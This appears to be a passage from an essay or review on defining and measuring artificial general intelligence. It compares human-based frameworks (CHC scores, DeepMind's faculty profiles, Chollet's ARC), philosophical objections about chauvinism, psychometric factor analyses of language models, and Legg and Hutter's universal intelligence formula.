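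Full marks are harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. The threshold for full marks on Raven's matrices is set so that nine people in ten would miss it, and the mathematics tests include competition problems and multivariable calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100 percent represents someone who has mastered every domain, not just someone with a degree. A machine could therefore be as versatile as most graduates and still not count as an AGI on their scale.

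They also don't intend the score to forecast automation. The iPhone has earned billions of dollars without being generally intelligent, so they distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", which would do almost every job better and more cheaply than people.

The web page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Jolakoski and colleagues were still using the GPT-5 figures in September 2026. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its score of 57 percent is a poor guide to current systems. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), written with Hiscott, the definition's co-author Adam Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that some system would reach 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance that one would do so by the end of 2030. Khoja later said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

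### What a total hides

A system could score 57 percent by being mediocre in every domain, or by excelling in half of them and doing very badly in the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this problem, using the example of an AI that scores 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage. They recommend publishing all ten domain scores with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to build the warning into the total. An ordinary average lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another, so Fourati uses a family of averages in which a number *p* controls how much it can make up:

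$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *n* is the number of domains and $s_i$ is the score out of 100 in domain *i*. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more, and in the limit only the lowest score counts.

Suppose one system scores 60 in all ten domains, while another scores 100 in six and 0 in four. Both average 60 by the ordinary arithmetic mean. With *p* = 0.5, the even system still scores 60, but the uneven one drops to 36. As *p* approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and the uneven system's score falls to 0.

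Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. Lowering the scores seems right, but the size of the reduction is partly arbitrary. GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0 because it scored zero in memory storage, and Fourati gets 16 only by replacing that zero with a tiny positive number. Fourati also notes that 24 is close to the 10 to 18 percent that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, since there is little reason to expect percentages on such different scales to agree.

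The score also depends on how the domains are grouped. Jolakoski and colleagues sort eight of the ten into a fluid group and a crystallised group, and GPT-5 got 66 percent of the crystallised points. Without the two long-term memory domains, it got 97 percent. GPT-5 therefore had nearly all the knowledge of an educated adult only if "knowledge" excludes the ability to keep acquiring it.

### A profile in place of a score

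Google DeepMind's framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, has no total at all. It starts with eight faculties that they treat as the building blocks of human cognition:

- perception, which is taking in information through the senses or as text
- generation, which is producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowing and controlling one's own thinking
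- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the other faculties to work together. A person comforting a friend, for example, has to read the friend's face, remember what happened last week and hold back the first remark that comes to mind.

CHC is based mostly on differences between people's test scores. An ability that everyone had to the same degree would produce no correlations, so factor analysis couldn't find it. Burnell and colleagues also draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, which can show that a faculty matters even if healthy people hardly differ in it. This may be partly why they list attention and metacognition as separate faculties, while Hendrycks and colleagues don't.

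The two lists also differ in how they treat speed and social understanding. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a full domain, while Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it separately because it depends on hardware as well as thinking. Understanding other people is one of the ten faculties on Burnell and colleagues' list, but theory of mind is worth only 2 points out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, with a few related skills counted elsewhere. Both groups set out to copy human cognition and still produced different lists, so adopting the human-fit standard leaves a lot to decide.

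In DeepMind's procedure, testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that developers can't train on the answers. An outside party should audit them. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers plot the system's percentile among these adults on each faculty as a profile.

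Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample. This seems to understate what such a system can do, because few people would be above the median on everything. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be about one in eleven. A machine with that profile would have a more even spread of ability than the great majority of the people it was compared with.

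Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and the parts can be hard to separate. They admit that this is awkward, because a system that can search the web may do well on a history test without remembering any history, and it would be strange to say that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. At a minimum, they require that the human participants get the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem in their memory tests by switching search off.

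Burnell and colleagues have so far drawn profiles only for imaginary systems. They found good existing tests for some faculties but large gaps for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. When they announced the framework, they launched a public competition to build the missing tests. They say researchers still need to show how weakness in each faculty affects performance on practical tasks, so their functional reason for including all ten faculties is still a hypothesis.

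### Skill per unit of help

Some tests in both frameworks measure learning, but most measure what a system can already do. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is the wrong thing to measure, because we learn little from a system's skill at a task until we know how the system acquired it.

Wang's point about IQ tests applies to chess too. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong human player must be good at learning in general. But a programmer can give a machine almost any level of skill by writing chess knowledge into it or letting it play millions of practice games. Chollet thinks the intelligence on display then belongs mostly to the programmer.

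Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. His formula, with some of the indices left out, is:

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

The scope is the range of tasks we care about. For each task *T*, $\theta_T$ is the skill level the system must reach and $\omega_T$ is how much we value the task. *C* is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course.

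The fraction at the end is the most important part of the definition. *GD* is generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what the training examples show. It is near 0 if the best solution for the training examples also works for the real task, and near 1 if that solution hardly helps. *P* is priors, the share of the solution that the system contained before training began. *E* is experience, the amount of relevant new information the system received during training. A system scores high if it reaches the required skill on tasks unlike its training, with few priors and little experience.

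Suppose two programs learn the same puzzle game to the same level, so an ordinary test would rank them as equals. The generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so its fraction is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second has much of the solution built in, with priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.3, so its fraction is 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.75.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real tasks, because Chollet defines them using the length of the shortest program that solves a problem, and no general method exists for finding that program. In practice, the formula is a guide to designing tests. Because it divides by priors, to compare a person and a machine fairly, the tester must either measure what each started with or make their starting points the same.

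Chollet chose human innate knowledge as the shared starting point for test takers. Developmental psychologists call this Core Knowledge. It includes the expectation that objects hold together and persist, the idea that some things act toward goals, a sense of small numbers, and basic geometry such as symmetry. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is meant to require no other knowledge, such as French or the dates of battles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

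This equalises what the puzzles require, but test takers can still differ in how much experience they have with similar puzzles. A developer can train a machine on thousands of similar grids, and the final score won't show it.

Chollet's measure depends on human cognition only through the choice of tasks and starting point, and Chollet argues separately for basing both on humans. Nothing in the fraction itself is specific to humans, so someone studying octopuses could keep it and replace human instincts with octopus ones.

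### Why use humans as the model?

Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on humans because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. A single example can't show which of its features are essential, and some human traits, such as sleep and boredom, may not be. But uncertainty about what matters may be a reason to test for everything on the human list. A list that includes a faculty machines don't need will give some capable machine too low a score, while a list that omits one they do need may lead people to announce AGI and rely on a system with a serious gap. Someone who fears the second mistake more should prefer the longer list, at least until researchers know which items they can drop.

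The human theories also have a lot of evidence behind them. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, CHC rests on more than a century of factor analysis, and since around 2000 almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests have followed it, explicitly or implicitly. Psychologists have spent that time finding out which questions measure the same ability and which only seem to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, rates the CHC-based kind highly for drawing on this research and for specifying exactly whom the machine has to match. These are strong grounds for calling such a definition exact in Carnap's sense. But CHC has critics, even among psychologists, and tests made for people may not measure the same abilities in machines.

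Theories of human cognition also help testers find gaps in a model's abilities. Engineers can hide a weakness in one faculty by using a strength in another, a workaround called a "capability contortion". For example, a model that can't store new memories can reread a very long record of earlier work every time it starts. This may look like memory over an afternoon, but Hendrycks and colleagues, who coined the term, expect it to break down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. A tester who looked only at finished work might miss the problem, while one with a list of human faculties would test memory separately. Functionalists can publish a profile of abilities too, but they have to find their own list of things to test, while the human-fit standard already has one.

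Chollet makes the more ambitious argument that a measure of intelligence needs a human frame of reference to be meaningful. He starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, because whatever one gains on some problems it loses on others. So nothing is intelligent across all possible problems, and we have to say which range of problems we mean.

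People are good at drawing a short route through a set of points on a page. When they have to find the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule that always moves to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general only within the range of tasks that human life involves. He recommends openly using this range as the reference for defining intelligence, because it is also the range in which we know how to recognise intelligence and test for it.

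The first half of this argument is convincing. The theorem rules out a measure that treats every possible problem equally, and any measure said to have no frame of reference probably has an unstated one. But the theorem doesn't show that the frame must be human. The vast majority of possible problems have no pattern that anyone could learn, and a theorist could exclude those and still have a range far wider than the human one. Chollet's case for the narrower range is therefore mainly practical. It is a good case for using that range to compare machines with people, but a weaker one for using it to define intelligence in anything that might have it.

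### More than solving tasks

All three definitions measure intelligence by setting tasks, and some people who study human minds think this leaves too much out. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, and John Krakauer, a neuroscientist, held a working group on AGI in the spring of 2026. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), Mitchell says cognitive scientists think of intelligence as "much broader than just solving tasks". People learn quickly from one another, work out how tasks fit together, and change the physical world. Krakauer adds that art and science are especially hard to reduce to set problems, because curiosity drives them and nobody specifies the goal in advance.

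A test can cover some of this. DeepMind's list includes social cognition and learning by watching others, and a tester could leave the goal of a task open. Krakauer's point is harder to test, because anyone taking a test is working on a problem somebody else chose. A novelist, by contrast, has to decide that a book is worth writing before she can solve any of the problems of writing it. A machine could get full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' test without ever starting anything on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds a related gap in their CHC-based definition, which doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

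Mitchell's view only partly supports judging a definition by its fit with human cognition. It favours considering the whole of human cognition, but counts against using the test scores that make this standard exact. According to the Santa Fe Institute, cognitive scientists have come to disfavour measures such as IQ because these capture only a small part of natural ability. They generally avoid an overarching definition of intelligence and prefer experiments that compare how different minds handle the same situation.

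## Is human cognition too narrow a standard?

A definition modelled on human cognition could exclude a mind simply because it is unlike ours. Philosophers first raised this worry about minds in general. It also applies to definitions of general intelligence, but it is a much more serious problem for some than for others.

### Chauvinism and liberalism

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block describes two opposite ways a theory of mind can be wrong. A theory is chauvinist if it excludes things that have minds, and liberal if it includes things that lack them. For example, the theory that pain is a brain state is chauvinist if a creature without a brain could feel pain.

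Block asks us to imagine meeting Martians. We trade with them, watch their films and read their philosophy journals, and they seem about as different from us as other people do. Then psychologists from both planets discover that human and Martian minds work very differently. Someone designing a mind would have to choose, for example, whether to build in a skill or leave it to be learned, and whether to store many answers in memory or save space by working each one out when needed. Martian minds look like the result of choices opposite to those behind human minds. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that Martians don't think, and in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* he draws the same conclusion about intelligence.

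This is a strong objection to any definition that requires a mind to be organised like a human one. It is weaker against the ten-domain test of Hendrycks and colleagues, which scores what a test taker achieves. Martians who can follow our philosophy journals would do well on reading and reasoning. But a test based on a list of human faculties can still favour minds that work like ours. A Martian that kept little in memory and worked most things out afresh could lose points for memory and speed, even if it did the same job as well as a person.

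Defenders of the human-fit standard can reply that liberalism is also an error, and that a definition stripped of human detail is more likely to commit it. A functionalist who wants to include every possible creature might describe its inputs and outputs only as "inputs" and "outputs", without mentioning eyes or limbs. But an economy also has inputs and outputs. Block imagines a rich man who takes control of Bolivia's finances and rearranges them to have the same causal structure as his own mind. Block takes it as certain that the economy would still have no mental states. If the functionalist instead describes outputs as movements of arms and legs, she excludes any thinking creature shaped like a snake. Block doubts that any description avoids both errors.

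Defining general intelligence is easier than what functionalists attempted, which was to explain the mind in terms that didn't already assume one. That aim kept them from describing an output as "punching the offending person". A working definition of general intelligence can refer to winning a game or curing a patient, whatever body the winner or doctor has. Functional definitions may still count too many systems as intelligent for other reasons, but Block's dilemma about inputs and outputs doesn't show that they do.

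Block also considers a possible solution he calls universal psychology. Scientists would start with creatures that seem, before any theory, to have minds. They would look for laws that hold for most of these creatures and develop new concepts as they met new ones. Block is unsure whether such a science is possible. If it is, humans would be an obvious place to start, so fit with human cognition would be a reasonable standard for now but could become obsolete.

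### The seagull test

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagines a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals anyone has seen. Two philosophers try to define flying. Moving through the air isn't enough, because a thrown pebble does that. Staying up isn't enough either, because clouds and balloons do that, and neither is having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. So they give up on a definition and test for flight by comparison. They track a real seagull on one radar screen and a candidate machine on another, run any experiments they like, and certify the machine only if they can never tell which is which. Helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail this test, and seagulls from other islands might too.

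French thinks the Turing test has the same defect. He agrees that anything that passed would be intelligent, but he thinks a machine could be extremely intelligent and still fail. He imagines an interrogator who asks some people in advance to rate the made-up word "Flugly" from 0 to 10 as a name for a child's teddy bear, and then as the surname of a glamorous film star. She then asks both candidates the same questions and decides that the one whose answers are closer to the average is the human. "Flugly" suits a teddy bear because it faintly recalls "snugly" and "cuddly". French argues that only something that had experienced the world as people do would have enough of these associations to pass. Even a person with eyes on her knees might fail, because she would experience bicycles and crowded corridors so differently, though nobody thinks intelligence depends on where a person's eyes are.

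Ten years later, French (2000) still considered the test too hard for any machine that wasn't a physical, social and behavioural copy of a human. He seems to have underestimated how much a machine could learn about human life from text. Johnson reports for the University of California that in March 2025 judges in a Turing test took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. French's interrogator, with her poll results, would have been harder to fool. But the result fits his main complaint, because the machine outdid real humans at seeming human, which is not the same as thinking well.

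The islanders can defend their strict test. They had no theory of flight, the seagull was their only certain example of it, and the test kept them from certifying a kite. They also never claimed that a machine that failed the test couldn't fly. It would be a mistake to treat the test as a definition, because then a helicopter that failed it would not count as flying.

Modern tests based on human cognition are less strict than the seagull test. They resemble a checklist of things seagulls do, such as taking off, gliding, and diving for fish. A helicopter would score well on some of these but lose marks for not diving. The islanders would need to know what flight is before they could confidently remove diving from the list. French similarly concludes that the field may need a theory of intelligence more than a test for it.

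### Two ways to underrate a machine

Psychologists take seriously that a person can do well in an exam without being competent, for example by cheating, or do badly despite being competent, for example by panicking. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers who study language models look almost exclusively for success without competence, and they describe two biases that result.

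The first, "auxiliary oversight", is assuming that a model lacks an ability because it fails a task meant to test it. One experiment compared people and models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, where the reader has to match a verb with a noun much earlier in the sentence, as in "the keys that the man holds are rusty". People did better, but only they had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few worked examples, the models did at least as well as people.

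A model may also fail a test because it gets too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that could repeat an internal processing step as many times as the researchers allowed. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few steps the model favoured "jars", and after more steps it settled on "glow sticks". A tester who stopped it early would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

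It is harder to say which obstacles are incidental. In one kind of letter puzzle, ABC becomes ABE and the solver must work out what MNO becomes. Models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf find the second explanation plausible.

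This defence works well for a claim about analogy but less well for one about *general* intelligence, because a generally intelligent system should be able to count. The broader the ability being tested, the fewer obstacles are incidental to it. So a defender of the human-fit standard can accept that auxiliary oversight is a real bias and still mark the model down for its counting, though not for its analogical reasoning.

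Millière and Rathkopf call the second bias "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a machine can't really be competent if it gets its results in a different way from people. They imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition that differs from the one people use. The method works on sums the model has never seen, so they see no reason to deny that the model can add. A model that had only memorised a huge table of sums, like a Blockhead for arithmetic, would not be competent, because its method would not generalise.

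Millière and Rathkopf also answer the objection that human cognition is the only appropriate standard for these models, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learned from human writing. They agree that research has to start from human abilities. But following the philosopher Ali Boyle, they treat these abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as conditions that every thinker must meet. For example, a definition of memory that required neurons would rule out memory in machines before anyone ran an experiment.

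This reply seems right about definitions, but we still have a practical reason to prefer human methods, because we know more about where they fail. If a child forgets to carry, a teacher can guess which sums the child will get wrong. A tester who knows only that a machine's method is unfamiliar has to check many more cases before relying on it.

### When a test changes its meaning

Even a carefully run test may measure different things in people and machines. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) list five assumptions that they think may be holding research back, including one behind the use of tests designed for humans. Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare groups of people. For example, an arithmetic test with long written questions may measure arithmetic in native English speakers but partly measure command of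 English in recent immigrants.

A test measures the same thing in two populations if people or machines with the same ability can expect the same score, whichever population they belong to. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. In a simple model, a score *x* depends on an ability *θ* as follows:

$$x = \tau + \lambda\theta + \varepsilon$$

Here *τ* is the expected score at an ability of 0, *λ* is how many points each unit of ability adds, and *ε* is random error. To compare scores across two populations, we need *τ* and *λ* to be the same in both. Suppose that each unit of ability adds 10 points for everyone, but *τ* is 20 for people and 60 for machines, because the machines were trained on similar questions. A person with an ability of 5 and a machine with an ability of 1 would then both be expected to score 70. The test would still rank the machines correctly against one another,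 but it would greatly overrate them against people. If *λ* differed too, a ten-point gap between two machines would reflect a different gap in ability than a ten-point gap between two people. And if the machines' scores depended on a different ability, no adjustment would make them comparable with people's scores.

Practice can change what a test measures, even in people. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, describe two students who practised repeating strings of digits for about 250 hours. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits, but these students reached 68 and 82. In another study, training with digits didn't improve people's memory for letters. We can therefore infer very little about the rest of someone's memory from a
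 score of 82 reached through practice, though we might infer quite a lot from an unpractised person's score of 9.

The same problem affects Raven's matrices, which Hendrycks and colleagues use to test induction. In one study that Gignac and Szodorai cite, people who retook a 36-question version got about two more questions right each time. Other studies suggest that such gains come from familiarity with the format, not better reasoning. Many AI researchers train systems on puzzles of this type, though psychologists would not accept an IQ score from a person who had prepared this way. One review of the field noted that the 60 puzzles in a standard set are too few to train on.

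*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) claims far more than its evidence supports. It reports that eight models all got full marks on a 50-question test of knowledge, and fairly objects that such a test can't tell the models apart. It then calculates the probability of these scores if every model had guessed, but the tiny result shows only that they weren't guessing. The paper also presents as a theorem the claim that any general factor in language models has nothing in common with the human one. It lists four supposed causes of the factor in models but does not derive the claim from them.

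Supporters of human-based tests have a good answer to the narrower worry about practice. They can keep the questions secret, as DeepMind's framework requires, and check whether the scores predict anything. Human intelligence tests are useful largely because they predict performance at school and at work. If a machine's profile predicted its performance on new practical tasks, the profile would be a useful measure even if its parts didn't mean quite what they mean in people. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study adopts model to predict how AI will perform* describes a method called ADeLe that takes this approach. ADeLe rates how much each task demands on 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. It builds a profile of a model from the model's results on the rated tasks, then uses that profile to predict results on tasks the model hasn't seen.

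### Do language models have a general factor?

If the same few abilities explained test scores in both people and machines, that would be some evidence that the tests measure the same things in both. Several researchers have therefore treated language models as if they were people taking an IQ test, and run factor analyses on their scores. A single general factor usually accounts for 35 to 50 percent of the variance in scores between people, and often for a much larger share between language models.

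Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), started with 3,862 models listed on the Hugging Face website and cut the list to 591 because many were near copies of each other. They analyzed the models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, using confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a structure proposed in advance fits the data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that their general factor accounts for 65.6 percent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac also found a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

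Two analyses from 2026 found even larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* applied exploratory factor analysis, which doesn't assume a structure in advance, to 156 models and 10 tests. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* collected scores for 39 models released up to December 2025, but only 19 had results on all five of its main tests. It used principal component analysis, a related technique, to find the weighted total of scores that captures the most variance. That total captured 90 percent. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because principal component analysis also counts variance specific to one test.

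A large general factor can arise without a general ability. Suppose we tested a group of people aged from four to forty on vocabulary, arithmetic and drawing. The older ones would do better at everything, so one factor would account for most of the variance, even if the three skills had little to do with each other. Release dates have a similar effect on language models, because newer models are usually better at everything. When *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed the trend over time, the share of variance explained by one factor fell from 90 to 77 percent.

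That is still a high figure, but models released in the same month also differ in size and in how much their developers spent on them. Most learned from overlapping collections of Internet text, and companies know which tests their customers look at. Spending more on training can improve a model's results on all of these tests, whether or not the model uses one shared mechanism for them. Thomson's warning about Spearman's correlations applies even more strongly here, because models, unlike children, can be developed to do well on a published list of tests.

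The content of the tests also explains some of the correlations. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a general factor too, but a mathematics test and a broad knowledge test that contained mathematics questions were more closely related than that factor could explain. Gignac and Szodorai describe a 2023 study led by Burnell that gave 27 tests to 29 models and found three factors rather than one. These were comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, though they were positively correlated with each other.

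*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that models have been growing more specialised beneath the general factor. One piece of evidence is that the general factor's share fell from 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent among those released from September 2024 onward. But the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, which the paper says is too few for a firm statistical conclusion.

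The other piece of evidence is that once the general factor is removed, seven of the ten correlations between tests become negative, with an average of −0.24. A negative average is expected because all five tests have almost the same weight in the general factor, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on some tests must then be below it on others. With five tests of equal weight and equal remaining variance, the correlations have to average exactly −0.25, however specialised the models are. The pattern among the tests is more informative. Hard mathematics still correlates positively with hard science, and simple arithmetic correlates positively with writing code.

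So the evidence shows that a model that does well on one of these tests will probably do well on the others, but not whether this is because of general ability or shared training. Experiments could distinguish the two. Gignac and Szodorai point out that researchers can alter machines in ways they could never alter people, for example by changing a system's processing speed and seeing whether the correlations change. Researchers could also train otherwise identical models on different subjects. If extra training in law made a model better at geometry, that would be much better evidence of a general ability than another correlation.

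### Intelligence without achievement

Gignac and Szodorai use the effects of practice to argue for new definitions. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual-cognitive [processes]". They define artificial intelligence the same way, except that an artificial system achieves the goal using "computational algorithms". For testing, the goal becomes a standardised task that is new to the test taker and has answers experts agree on.

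Both definitions describe a function, reaching new goals, and then briefly describe the kind of system that performs it. So two psychologists who know the human research well chose a definition that doesn't require a machine to have human faculties. They do expect intelligence to have many dimensions, and they recommend the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as a guide to testing them. They also object to defining intelligence as learning, because learning is only a small part of that theory. This is a sensible compromise because it uses human psychology to guide testing without making it the standard for what counts as intelligent.

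They concluded in 2024 that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but much less evidence of intelligence. They were judging the systems of that time, many of which had trained on questions like the ones in their tests. A machine can meet the standard, though. If it solves a problem that nobody has ever solved, it has done more than repeat what it practised, however much it has read.

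Their definition of AGI is the variance that AI systems' scores share across many different tasks, by analogy with the general factor in people. This makes AGI a pattern in a group's scores rather than a level of ability. Dogs, deer and orangutans have general factors too, so a collection of weak programs could show AGI if those that did better on one task tended to do better on the others. A single machine couldn't show it, however capable it was, because the correlation has to be measured across a group.

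Someone who asks whether AGI has arrived wants to know what some machine can do, so this definition does poorly on Carnap's first criterion, similarity to ordinary use. But it does expose an ambiguity in the word "general". Psychologists who call intelligence general usually mean that different abilities correlate, while AI researchers usually mean that one system has many abilities.

### Are humans general at all?

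These critics all accept that humans are at least one clear example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long denied this. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", and that we can speak only of rat-level, cat-level or human-level intelligence. The paper agrees that humans aren't general, because there are tasks no human could ever learn.

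LeCun later dismissed the idea of general intelligence on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence is the ability to do well in every environment that a computer could simulate, and humans don't have it. Hassabis makes the weaker claim that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

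LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that humans are general in neither sense. They argue that people have limited time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player in history, who plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. In their view, evolution specialised humans for survival in the physical world, and people adapt well only to tasks that resemble the ones their ancestors faced.

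Neither definition of generality is much use for comparing minds. With unlimited time and memory, a very simple program could learn anything computable by trying every possible program until one fitted the data, so by Hassabis's standard it would be as general as a person. LeCun compares human abilities with all possible problems, and humans can solve almost none of them. But the same is true of rats and of any machine we could build, so his comparison can't explain why a person can learn tax law and a rat can't.

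Using chess as an example also confuses level of skill with generality. Carlsen loses to a computer, but he learned a game that played no part in human evolution, and he plays it far better than any other animal could. This is evidence that humans can adapt well beyond the tasks that shaped them. LeCun and his co-authors give a better example, echolocation, which bats do far better than humans. But some blind people learn to locate objects by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes.

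A defender of the human-fit standard could drop the word "general". Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a machine matches a well-educated adult, and that question still makes sense if adults are specialists. LeCun and his co-authors anticipate this reply and answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that calling humans general has led researchers to aim at imitating them. That worry about research priorities is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a comparison with humans is inaccurate.

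They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as an alternative goal. A system meets this goal if it is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. The proposal avoids one fault of human-based tests, which give a machine no credit for learning something no person could.

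But the definition relies on humans more than LeCun and his co-authors' criticism of other definitions would suggest. Its first half still uses human abilities to set both the range of tasks and the level to beat. The definition also sounds very general for a proposal in favour of specialisation. They say that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry, yet a system that met their definition could learn to do both better than we can. They could reply that the system would train separate specialists, but it would still need to be very general to train them.

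Speed of learning also means little unless testers account for what a system started with, as Chollet does. LeCun and his co-authors leave open what makes a task useful, suggesting only that it might be economic value or whatever society agrees on. Either way, the choice of tasks would still depend on human interests, even where it no longer depended on human abilities.

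## What do functional definitions say, and how is the function measured?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares count anything that does the work of intelligence as intelligent, whatever it has inside. They compare intelligence to engines in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book against building superhuman AI. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster running in a wheel have very few parts in common, but a physicist can call all three engines because each converts some other form of energy into motion. A rock isn't an engine because it doesn't do this.

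A functional definition of intelligence has to specify both what work intelligence does and how to measure it. Engineers agree on what work an engine does and can measure the output of both a motor and an animal in watts, but intelligence has no agreed unit.

### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes in information and acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on. A tester can't explain a goal to a dog or to most programs, so Legg and Hutter use rewards, as animal trainers do. The environment sends the agent a number, called the reward, along with its other observations, and the agent has to work out which actions earn more reward.

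In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if she is right. With fair coins, she should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a player who learns from the results may switch to zero or two. A tester can set almost any task this way by choosing what to reward, such as winning at chess or getting out of a maze.

Their formula adds up an agent's expected rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate:

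$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay more than 1 in total.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
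- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of program.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Simple environments count for more, partly because nobody can spread weight equally over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter also think that an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers, but its fifth number is 58. The data don't rule out 58, but we choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, an agent that reasons this way will do better on average. The "no free lunch" theorem, which Chollet used to argue for a human frame of reference, counts every possible problem equally, so it doesn't apply when the weights are unequal.

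Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a basic learning program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. The program usually takes that action, but one time in ten it picks one at random. It would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but it ranks higher overall because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

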